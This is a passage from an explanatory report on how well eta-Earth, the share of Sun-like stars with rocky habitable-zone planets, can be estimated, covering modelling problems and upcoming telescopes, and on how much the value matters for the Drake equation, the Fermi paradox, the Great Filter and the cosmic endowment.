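Extrapolating from short orbits to long ones has a different problem. Pascucci, Mulders and Lopez argued in 2019 that many small planets close to their stars are sub-Neptunes that lost their hydrogen and helium when the star's X-rays and ultraviolet light heated the gas, leaving a bare rocky core. This radiation is much weaker in the habitable zone, so a similar planet there would be more likely to keep its gas and wouldn't count as rocky. A model that treats the bare cores as typical therefore predicts too many rocky planets on long orbits. Pascucci's group used the same method and habitable zone as an earlier study but left out planets with periods under 25 days,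 and got an η⊕ 4 to 8 times lower.

Surveys of young star clusters support this argument. They have found that sub-Neptunes are more common there than around stars billions of years old, as expected if many of these planets lose their gas. The scarcity of planets of 1.5 to 2 R⊕ also fits the argument, since a planet that loses its gas shrinks from above that range to below it.

But the scarcity has other possible explanations. In one theory, planets collect their gas late, when little is left in the disc around the young star, so some are rocky from the start, and rocky planets can also form on long orbits. If this is right, small planets close to their stars may be a better guide to the habitable zone than Pascucci's group assumed, and leaving them out could make the estimate too low. Bryson and colleagues think current data aren't enough to distinguish between the theories.

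He and Ford (2026), in *Architectures of Exoplanetary Systems. IV*, calculated how much gas loss would matter. They generated artificial planetary systems, simulated what Kepler would have detected, and adjusted the model until the simulated detections resembled the real catalogue. They then compared two versions of a new model that includes gas loss with an earlier model that doesn't. The table gives the average number of planets per star.

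| Planets counted | Without gas loss | With gas loss |
|---|---|---|
| All planets of 0.5–10 R⊕, 3–300 days | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| 0.8–1.2 R⊕, 180–270 days | 0.081 | 0.035–0.038 |
| Earth-like composition, 0.1–4 Earth masses, 180–300 days | 0.21 | 0.075–0.079 |

The total hardly changes, but the number of planets with an Earth-like composition on long orbits falls by a factor of nearly three. The new model is more realistic in an important way, because it can produce the scarcity of planets near 2 R⊕, which the earlier one can't. Still, only a few percent of its simulated catalogues show a gap as deep as the real one. The model also assumes that radiation strips planets of their gas, so it can't show that this happened.

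He and Ford stopped at orbital periods of 300 days because they considered further extrapolation too risky. For the Sun, that range includes the innermost part of the optimistic habitable zone, which starts at about 240 days, but none of the conservative zone, which starts at about 340. Their result is therefore a guide to how far η⊕ might fall, not an estimate of η⊕ itself.

The planets close to a star may also be a poor guide to those in its habitable zone. Neighbouring planets tend to be similar in size and regularly spaced, but Bryson and colleagues cite evidence from Millholland, He and Zink (2022) that this pattern ends at orbital periods of about 100 to 300 days. Beyond that, Kepler found fewer planets than the pattern predicts, even after allowing for the telescope's declining sensitivity. Either these compact systems end there, or their outer planets are smaller or more widely spaced.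 In each case, extending the inner pattern into the habitable zone of a Sun-like star would predict too many detectable planets.

Published error bars leave out most of these problems. They cover the uncertainty from the small number of detections and, in studies that correct for reliability, the chance that some candidates are false. They typically don't cover the possibility that the fitted formula is wrong outside the range of the data. Bryson and colleagues believe this is a dominant source of uncertainty, and nobody knows how large the error is. The error bars also omit the unknown completeness beyond 500 days, but its effect is limited, since the two extreme cases Bryson's group calculated in 2020 differ by less than half of the average estimate.

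### What could settle the value

The quickest improvement may come from Kepler's existing data. Bryson is part of an effort to reprocess them from the original pixels. Software could check whether each dip looks like a real change in a star's brightness or a detector fault. With fewer false alarms to remove, the vetting could be less strict and keep more real planets. A newer method of measuring brightness also improves precision by about 20% for most of Kepler's fainter targets. As the removal test shows, even a few more reliable candidates could change the estimate considerably.

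Adding artificial transits with periods up to 710 days would also determine completeness in that range. But reprocessing can't recover transits that happened after Kepler stopped observing. Accepting two transits instead of three would cover the habitable zones of all but the hottest stars, though it would also produce many more false alarms.

Three new space telescopes could add detections.

| Telescope | Status in December 2026 | Expected planets in habitable zones |
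|---|---|---|
| Roman (NASA) | Launched on 30 August 2026 | A few tens around Sun-like stars, not necessarily rocky, and a few tens of small planets around M dwarfs |
| PLATO (European Space Agency) | Launch planned for March 2027 | About a dozen Earth-size planets around G stars |
| Earth 2.0 (China) | Launch planned for 2028, according to Bryson and colleagues | 10 to 20 small planets around F, G and K stars |

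Roman will probably help least with η⊕ as astronomers now define it. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Dark Universe-Seeking Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope Launches* (2026) confirms the launch, and collectSPACE's *NASA launches Roman Space Telescope to provide wide view of cosmos* (2026) describes a three-month journey to its observing position. Roman will find planets around Sun-like stars mainly by microlensing, in which the gravity of a star and its planet briefly magnifies the light of a more distant star. This reveals the planet's mass relative to its star's but not the planet's radius, so the results won't be directly comparable with Kepler's. Roman should also find small planets by transits, but those planets orbit M dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than Sun-like stars.

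PLATO is a more direct successor to Kepler. ESA's *Plato's electronics ready for space* (2026) reports that the spacecraft has passed its last major test before launch. *The Expected Yield of Venus Zone Terrestrial Planets from PLATO* (Kane, Miles and colleagues, 2026) states that its 26 cameras will monitor at least 245,000 stars, which are much brighter than Kepler's typical targets. Other telescopes may be able to measure the masses of planets around the brightest of these stars. Mass and radius together show whether a planet is likely to be rocky, so these measurements would help test Pascucci's argument.

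The main difficulty is that PLATO's baseline plan is to watch two fields for two years each, so a planet with a one-year orbit would transit only twice. Without a third transit to confirm the spacing, it would be hard to tell such a planet from noise. The mission team is also considering three years on a single field, which would allow three transits.

Even a dozen certain detections would leave a counting error of about 29% (1/√12). The forecast of a dozen also depends on how common such planets are, which is what astronomers are trying to measure. Kane and colleagues call the assumed occurrence rates the largest source of uncertainty in PLATO's expected yield.

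Earth 2.0 could do the most to extend Kepler's results. It will spend four years observing a large area that includes Kepler's entire field. On its own, it could record three transits only for planets with periods up to about 730 days, hardly better than Kepler. But a planet with an 800-day period would usually transit at least three times in the two sets of observations combined. The combined data could therefore cover the habitable zones of stars from early K to late F, including Sun-like stars.

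New transits of Kepler's doubtful candidates would also show that the candidates are real, and a clear failure to see any would count against them. PLATO may help too. Its first field is in the southern sky, but its team plans to observe part of Kepler's northern field later. If Earth 2.0 launches in 2028, its four-year survey will end in 2032 at the earliest.

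## How much does eta-Earth matter to the Drake equation, the Fermi paradox and the cosmic endowment?

A tenfold uncertainty in η⊕ is a serious problem for telescope designers, but it matters much less in arguments about other civilisations and humanity's distant future, because those arguments also depend on numbers that are far more uncertain.

### The Drake equation

In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed a way to estimate N, the number of civilisations in the Galaxy whose signals we could detect today:

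$$N = R_* \, f_p \, n_e \, f_l \, f_i \, f_c \, L$$

*The importance of continents, oceans and plate tectonics* (Stern and Gerya, 2024) lists the values that Drake's group guessed at the time. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses ranges intended to reflect how little scientists know.

| Factor | Meaning | Drake's group, 1961 | Sandberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
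| R* | Stars formed in the Galaxy per year | 1 | 1–100 |
| f_p | Share of stars with planets | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–1 |
| n_e | Planets suited to life per planetary system | 1–5 | 0.1–1 |
| f_l | Share of those planets where life starts | 1 | About 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 |
| f_i | Share of planets with life where intelligence evolves | 1 | 0.001–1 |
| f_c | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.1–0.2 | 0.01–1 |
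| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 1,000–100 million | 100–10 billion |

The 1961 values multiply out to between 20 and 50 million civilisations.

η⊕ enters through n_e. *The Drake Equation as a Function of Spectral Type and Time* (2017) treats the two as the same quantity and puts n_e at 0.02 to 0.22 for G and K stars. That is too simple. Fernandes and colleagues describe η⊕ as a step towards n_e, which also depends on the share of habitable-zone planets where life could really develop. On the other hand, η⊕ leaves out M dwarfs, which are about three-quarters of all stars, and places outside the habitable zone, such as the icy moons of giant planets. So n_e could be smaller or larger than η⊕.

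Sandberg and colleagues report that published arguments put n_e anywhere from below 10⁻¹² to above 1. Some of this range arises only because authors assign the same requirement to different terms of the equation. One author counts plate tectonics towards whether a planet is suitable, while another counts it towards the chance that life or intelligence develops. The product is the same as long as no estimate includes it twice.

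### How many such planets the Galaxy has

Multiplying η⊕ by the number of Sun-like stars gives the number of rocky habitable-zone planets around them. The best-known figure, "at least 300 million", comes from NASA's *About Half of Sun-Like Stars Could Host Rocky, Potentially Habitable Planets*, a press release on the 2020 study by Bryson and colleagues. The figure uses a rate of 7%, the bottom of the study's 95% interval, which implies about 4.3 billion stars, a number the press release doesn't give. For that many stars, the study's central values of 0.37 to 0.60 would give 1.6 to 2.6 billion planets.

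The star count is also somewhat low. The Galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and roughly a fifth of them are F, G or K stars. With 20 billion such stars, even the 7% rate gives 1.4 billion planets. The definition of a Sun-like star can therefore change the total about as much as the choice between Bryson's and Bergsten's values of η⊕.

Further requirements reduce the total much more. *Eta Earth Revisited II* (Scherf, Lammer and Sproß, 2024) estimates how many planets in the Galaxy could have an atmosphere like Earth's, mostly nitrogen and oxygen with a little carbon dioxide, in which complex life might evolve. Its model accounts for where and when the Galaxy's stars formed, whether such an atmosphere would survive each star's radiation, and the need for oceans, dry land and possibly a large moon. It gives at most 250,000 planets (with an error range of 10,000 to 7.4 million) if the atmosphere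 can contain up to 10% carbon dioxide, and at most 60,000 if the limit is 1%. The true numbers could be lower, because the model omits requirements that nobody can yet quantify.

Spohn, Roberge and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, break this result into two steps. Between 0.5% and 2% of the Galaxy's stars could host a planet with such an atmosphere, and about one in 10,000 of those planets would have it. The second step lowers the estimate far more than the first, and it rests on models, since no telescope can yet examine the air of an Earth-size planet in the habitable zone of a Sun-like star. Spohn's group then keeps only planets with a favourable balance of land and water, which reduces the count to a few percent of its previous value. But Scherf's model already allowed for land and oceans, so this probably counts part of the same requirement twice.

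Stern and Gerya argue that a technological civilisation needs both sea and land, because complex life has to start in the sea but creatures can learn to use fire and electricity only on land. They think it also needs at least 500 million years of plate tectonics, which speeds up evolution by supplying nutrients and by continually creating and breaking up habitats. Scherf and Lammer (2025), in *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?*, add that technology requires enough oxygen for things to burn.

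For a planet of Earth's size, Stern and Gerya allow only 0.3 to 1.2 times Earth's surface water. With less water, the ridges where new ocean floor forms would rise above the sea and plate tectonics would probably stop, while with more, the sea would cover nearly all the land. They estimate that 0.02% to 1% of planets are in this range and that fewer than 17% have long-lasting plate tectonics. Multiplying the two fractions gives a result below 0.00003 to 0.002.

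They substitute this for f_i, which Drake's group had set at 1. The 1961 range of 20 to 50 million civilisations then becomes 0.0006 to 100,000. (Stern and Gerya give the lower end as 0.006 because they start from 200 civilisations, but the factors they list multiply to 20.)

The water estimate is rough because it compares the permitted range with the full range from dry to half water, and treats all amounts in that range as equally likely. Simulations of planets around M dwarfs gave a similar answer, 0.06% to 0.22%, which is some support. The case for plate tectonics is more doubtful. Spohn and colleagues think the important process is the cycling of material between a planet's interior and surface, and that earlier kinds of tectonics on Earth probably did this too.

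Still, either set of requirements could lower the count by a factor of several hundred or more, while published values of η⊕ differ by a factor of about 100 at most.

### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the enormous number of stars and the lack of any sign of other civilisations. With so many places for life to start, even a small chance at each seems to imply that other civilisations should exist and that we should have noticed them. The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have raised the paradox over lunch in 1950 by asking where everybody was.

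Frank and Sullivan (2015), in *A New Empirical Constraint on the Prevalence of Technological Species*, calculated how small the chance would have to be for humans to be the only technological species that has ever existed. Extinct civilisations count here, so L drops out, and the rest of the equation reduces to two terms:

$$A = N_{\rm planets} \times f_{bt}$$

A is the number of technological species in the history of the observable universe, and f_bt is the chance that a habitable-zone planet ever produces one. Frank and Sullivan took 2 × 10²² stars and 0.2 planets per star, a value from Petigura's study, which gives 4 × 10²¹ planets. The expected number of species is then one if f_bt is 1/(4 × 10²¹), or 2.5 × 10⁻²². To be conservative, they set A at 0.01, which lowers the threshold for f_bt to 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴.

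If η⊕ were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 2.5 × 10⁻²³. In *Semi-empirical Estimates of the Cosmic Planet Formation Rate*, Lapi, Boco and colleagues (2024) counted habitable planets much more strictly and found only about 10¹⁸ in the part of the universe whose light has reached us. Their threshold is a few times 10⁻¹⁸.

These tiny thresholds don't show that we aren't the only ones, because the calculation doesn't constrain f_bt, which could easily be far below all of them. Suppose life could start only from one particular RNA chain of 100 units. There are four kinds of unit, so a randomly assembled chain would have a 1 in 4¹⁰⁰ chance of being the right one, or about 10⁻⁶⁰. Many different chains might work, and a huge number of chains would form on a planet, but nobody knows either number. Frank and Sullivan themselves say that no theory guides estimates of f_bt.

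This uncertainty is the basis of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's answer to the Fermi paradox. They illustrate it with nine made-up factors, each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the average of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because sometimes several factors are small at once.

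"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" assigns a range of values to each factor in the Drake equation. The resulting N, the number of detectable civilizations in the Galaxy, has a mean of 27 million but a median of only 0.32. The paper puts the probability that we are alone at 52% for the Galaxy and 38% for the observable universe, before accounting for our failure to detect anyone else.

Most of the 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe comes from uncertainty about the origin of life, which spans about 200 orders of magnitude in the model, compared with one for n_e. If we make n_e ten times smaller throughout the model, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy rises from 52% to about 58%, while the chance that we are alone in the observable universe changes by less than one percentage point.

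The planet count matters much more to people who think the later steps are nearly certain. *The Astrobiological Copernican Weak and Strong Limits for Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2020) assumes that every suitable planet develops life as Earth did. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) uses Scherf's 250,000 planets and assumes that life starts on all of them. With assumptions like these, ten times as many planets means ten times as many civilisations, but the result depends far more on the assumption about life than on the planet count.

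Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, object that Sandberg's group ignored the one civilisation we know of, our own. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. That chance is under 5% when n is below 0.051, so they rule out those values. In their version of Sandberg's model, excluding them reduces the share of cases with n below 1 from 26% to 2.4%.

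Whether that is legitimate depends on an old dispute. The traditional view is that observers always find themselves on a planet where life arose, however rare that is, so we can't learn anything about the odds from our existence. Baak and Snoek reply that we should use the odds as they stood beforehand, just as a long run of heads is evidence for a two-headed coin. The comparison is imperfect because somebody would have been there to see the coin land tails. Either way, a better value of η⊕ wouldn't help, because their limit applies to the expected number of civilisations, whatever combination of planets and odds produces it.

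### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson argued in "The Great Filter" (1998) that something must stop nearly all dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads visibly among the stars. His list of steps starts with a suitable star system and continues through self-replicating molecules, complex cells and tool use to interstellar settlement. Since we see no such civilisation, at least one step must be very improbable. We may have passed that step by luck, but if it lies ahead, we will probably fail at it too.

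On this view, a high η⊕ is slightly bad news, because it means a lack of suitable planets doesn't explain why we see no sign of other civilizations. The improbable step must then lie elsewhere, possibly in our future. Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in 2008, when he hoped that space probes would find no life on Mars.

How bad the news is depends on how uncertain we are about the steps behind us. Suppose the combined chance of passing the steps ahead is between 10⁻⁸ and 1, with every factor of ten equally likely. The typical (geometric mean) chance is then 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the Galaxy has a billion suitable planets and no visible civilisation. The chance of passing all the steps, past and future, must then be below one in a billion. The table shows how this limit changes the typical chance for the steps ahead.

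| Possible chance of passing the steps behind us | Steps ahead, 1 billion planets | Steps ahead, 10 billion planets |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰⁰ to 1 | 1 in 10,650 | 1 in 10,650 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2.2 million |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend much on the details. If the past steps could be almost arbitrarily improbable, they easily explain the empty sky, and ten times as many planets would change almost nothing. If we were confident that the past steps weren't very hard, the empty sky would be alarming, and ten times as many planets would roughly halve our chances.

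Sandberg and colleagues reached the same conclusion with their full model. Accounting for the lack of visible civilisations reduced their median for f_l by a factor of 7 to 10³⁷, but their median for L by at most a factor of 2. They note that the conclusion could change if uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if f_c turned out to be extremely uncertain.

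Biology is far from shrinking it that much. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* cites estimates of the chance that life starts on a planet that range from vanishingly small to nearly certain. Evidence that life starts easily would therefore be much worse news than a high η⊕.

Hanson also assumes that successful civilisations would be visible. Sandberg and colleagues estimated a 52% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy, which rose only to 53% when they accounted for finding no signals from 1,000 nearby stars. The figure reached 99.6% when they assumed that civilisations settle the Galaxy and that we would notice. If interstellar settlement is impractical, or settlers are hard to see, the absence of visible civilisations needs much less explanation.

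### The cosmic endowment

The cosmic endowment is the total resources a civilisation starting from Earth could eventually reach. It is finite because the universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away too fast to catch. Even at the speed of light, a traveller leaving today could reach only galaxies that are now within about 16.5 billion light-years. That region is about 5% of the volume of the observable universe and contains something like 10²¹ stars.

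In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom estimated how many lives a delay in settling space would cost. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, which he took to have 10¹³ stars:

- **Biological lives.** If each star supports 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Each second of delay then costs about 10¹⁴ potential lives.
- **Computed lives.** If structures around each star perform 10⁴² operations per second and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each second of delay costs about 10²⁹ potential lives.

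η⊕ appears in neither calculation. Bostrom counted stars, and even his biological estimate simply assumes a population per star, without requiring an Earth-like planet. People could live in artificial habitats built from asteroids, for example.

η⊕ would matter if settlers needed natural Earth-like planets. Suppose that a fifth of the supercluster's stars are Sun-like and each suitable planet holds 10¹⁰ people. With an η⊕ of 0.1, the population would be 2 × 10²¹, and with 0.6 it would be 1.2 × 10²². If suitable planets were as rare as Scherf's maximum of 250,000 among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, it would be about 2.5 × 10¹⁷. Whether settlers can live anywhere with sunlight and raw materials therefore matters far more than the exact value of η⊕.

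The moral argument people build on such numbers depends even less on η⊕. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" (2021) that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in many of today's decisions. They also tested their argument with only 10¹⁴ future lives, which Earth alone could provide with 10 billion people per century for a million years.

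If habitable planets are rare, they are also harder to reach. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) warns that a second Earth might be too far away for a large population to move there. At a tenth of the speed of light, crossing 1% of the Galaxy's width takes 10,000 years, and the passengers would have to live on the ship throughout.

But η⊕ affects travel time fairly weakly, because the typical distance to the nearest habitable planet varies with the cube root of their rarity. NASA's 7% rate implies that the nearest one is probably within about 20 light-years, a trip of 200 years at that speed. If such planets were ten times rarer, the distance would only about double. With Scherf's 250,000 planets instead of 300 million, the distance would be about 210 light-years, or 2,100 years of travel. People who could keep a ship habitable for that long could probably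 build similar habitats when they arrived, and wouldn't need an Earth-like planet.

η⊕ could also matter through rivals. If other civilisations are expanding too, humanity will get only part of the reachable universe, and more habitable planets means more potential rivals. Suppose again that a fifth of the 10²¹ reachable stars are Sun-like. With an η⊕ of 0.1, they have 2 × 10¹⁹ suitable planets, so we should expect one rival if the chance per planet is 5 × 10⁻²⁰. With an η⊕ of 1, the chance need only be 5 × 10⁻²¹.

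The value of η⊕ makes much difference to whether humanity has rivals only if the true chance lies close to the range between these two numbers. If the chance is well above both, there are rivals whichever value is right, and if it is well below both, there are probably none. Given the spread that Sandberg and colleagues assume for the origin of life, the probability that it lies between the two numbers is less than 1%. Even then, rivals would reduce humanity's share of the resources but not necessarily the total number of lives, since they would presumably fill their own share with lives too.
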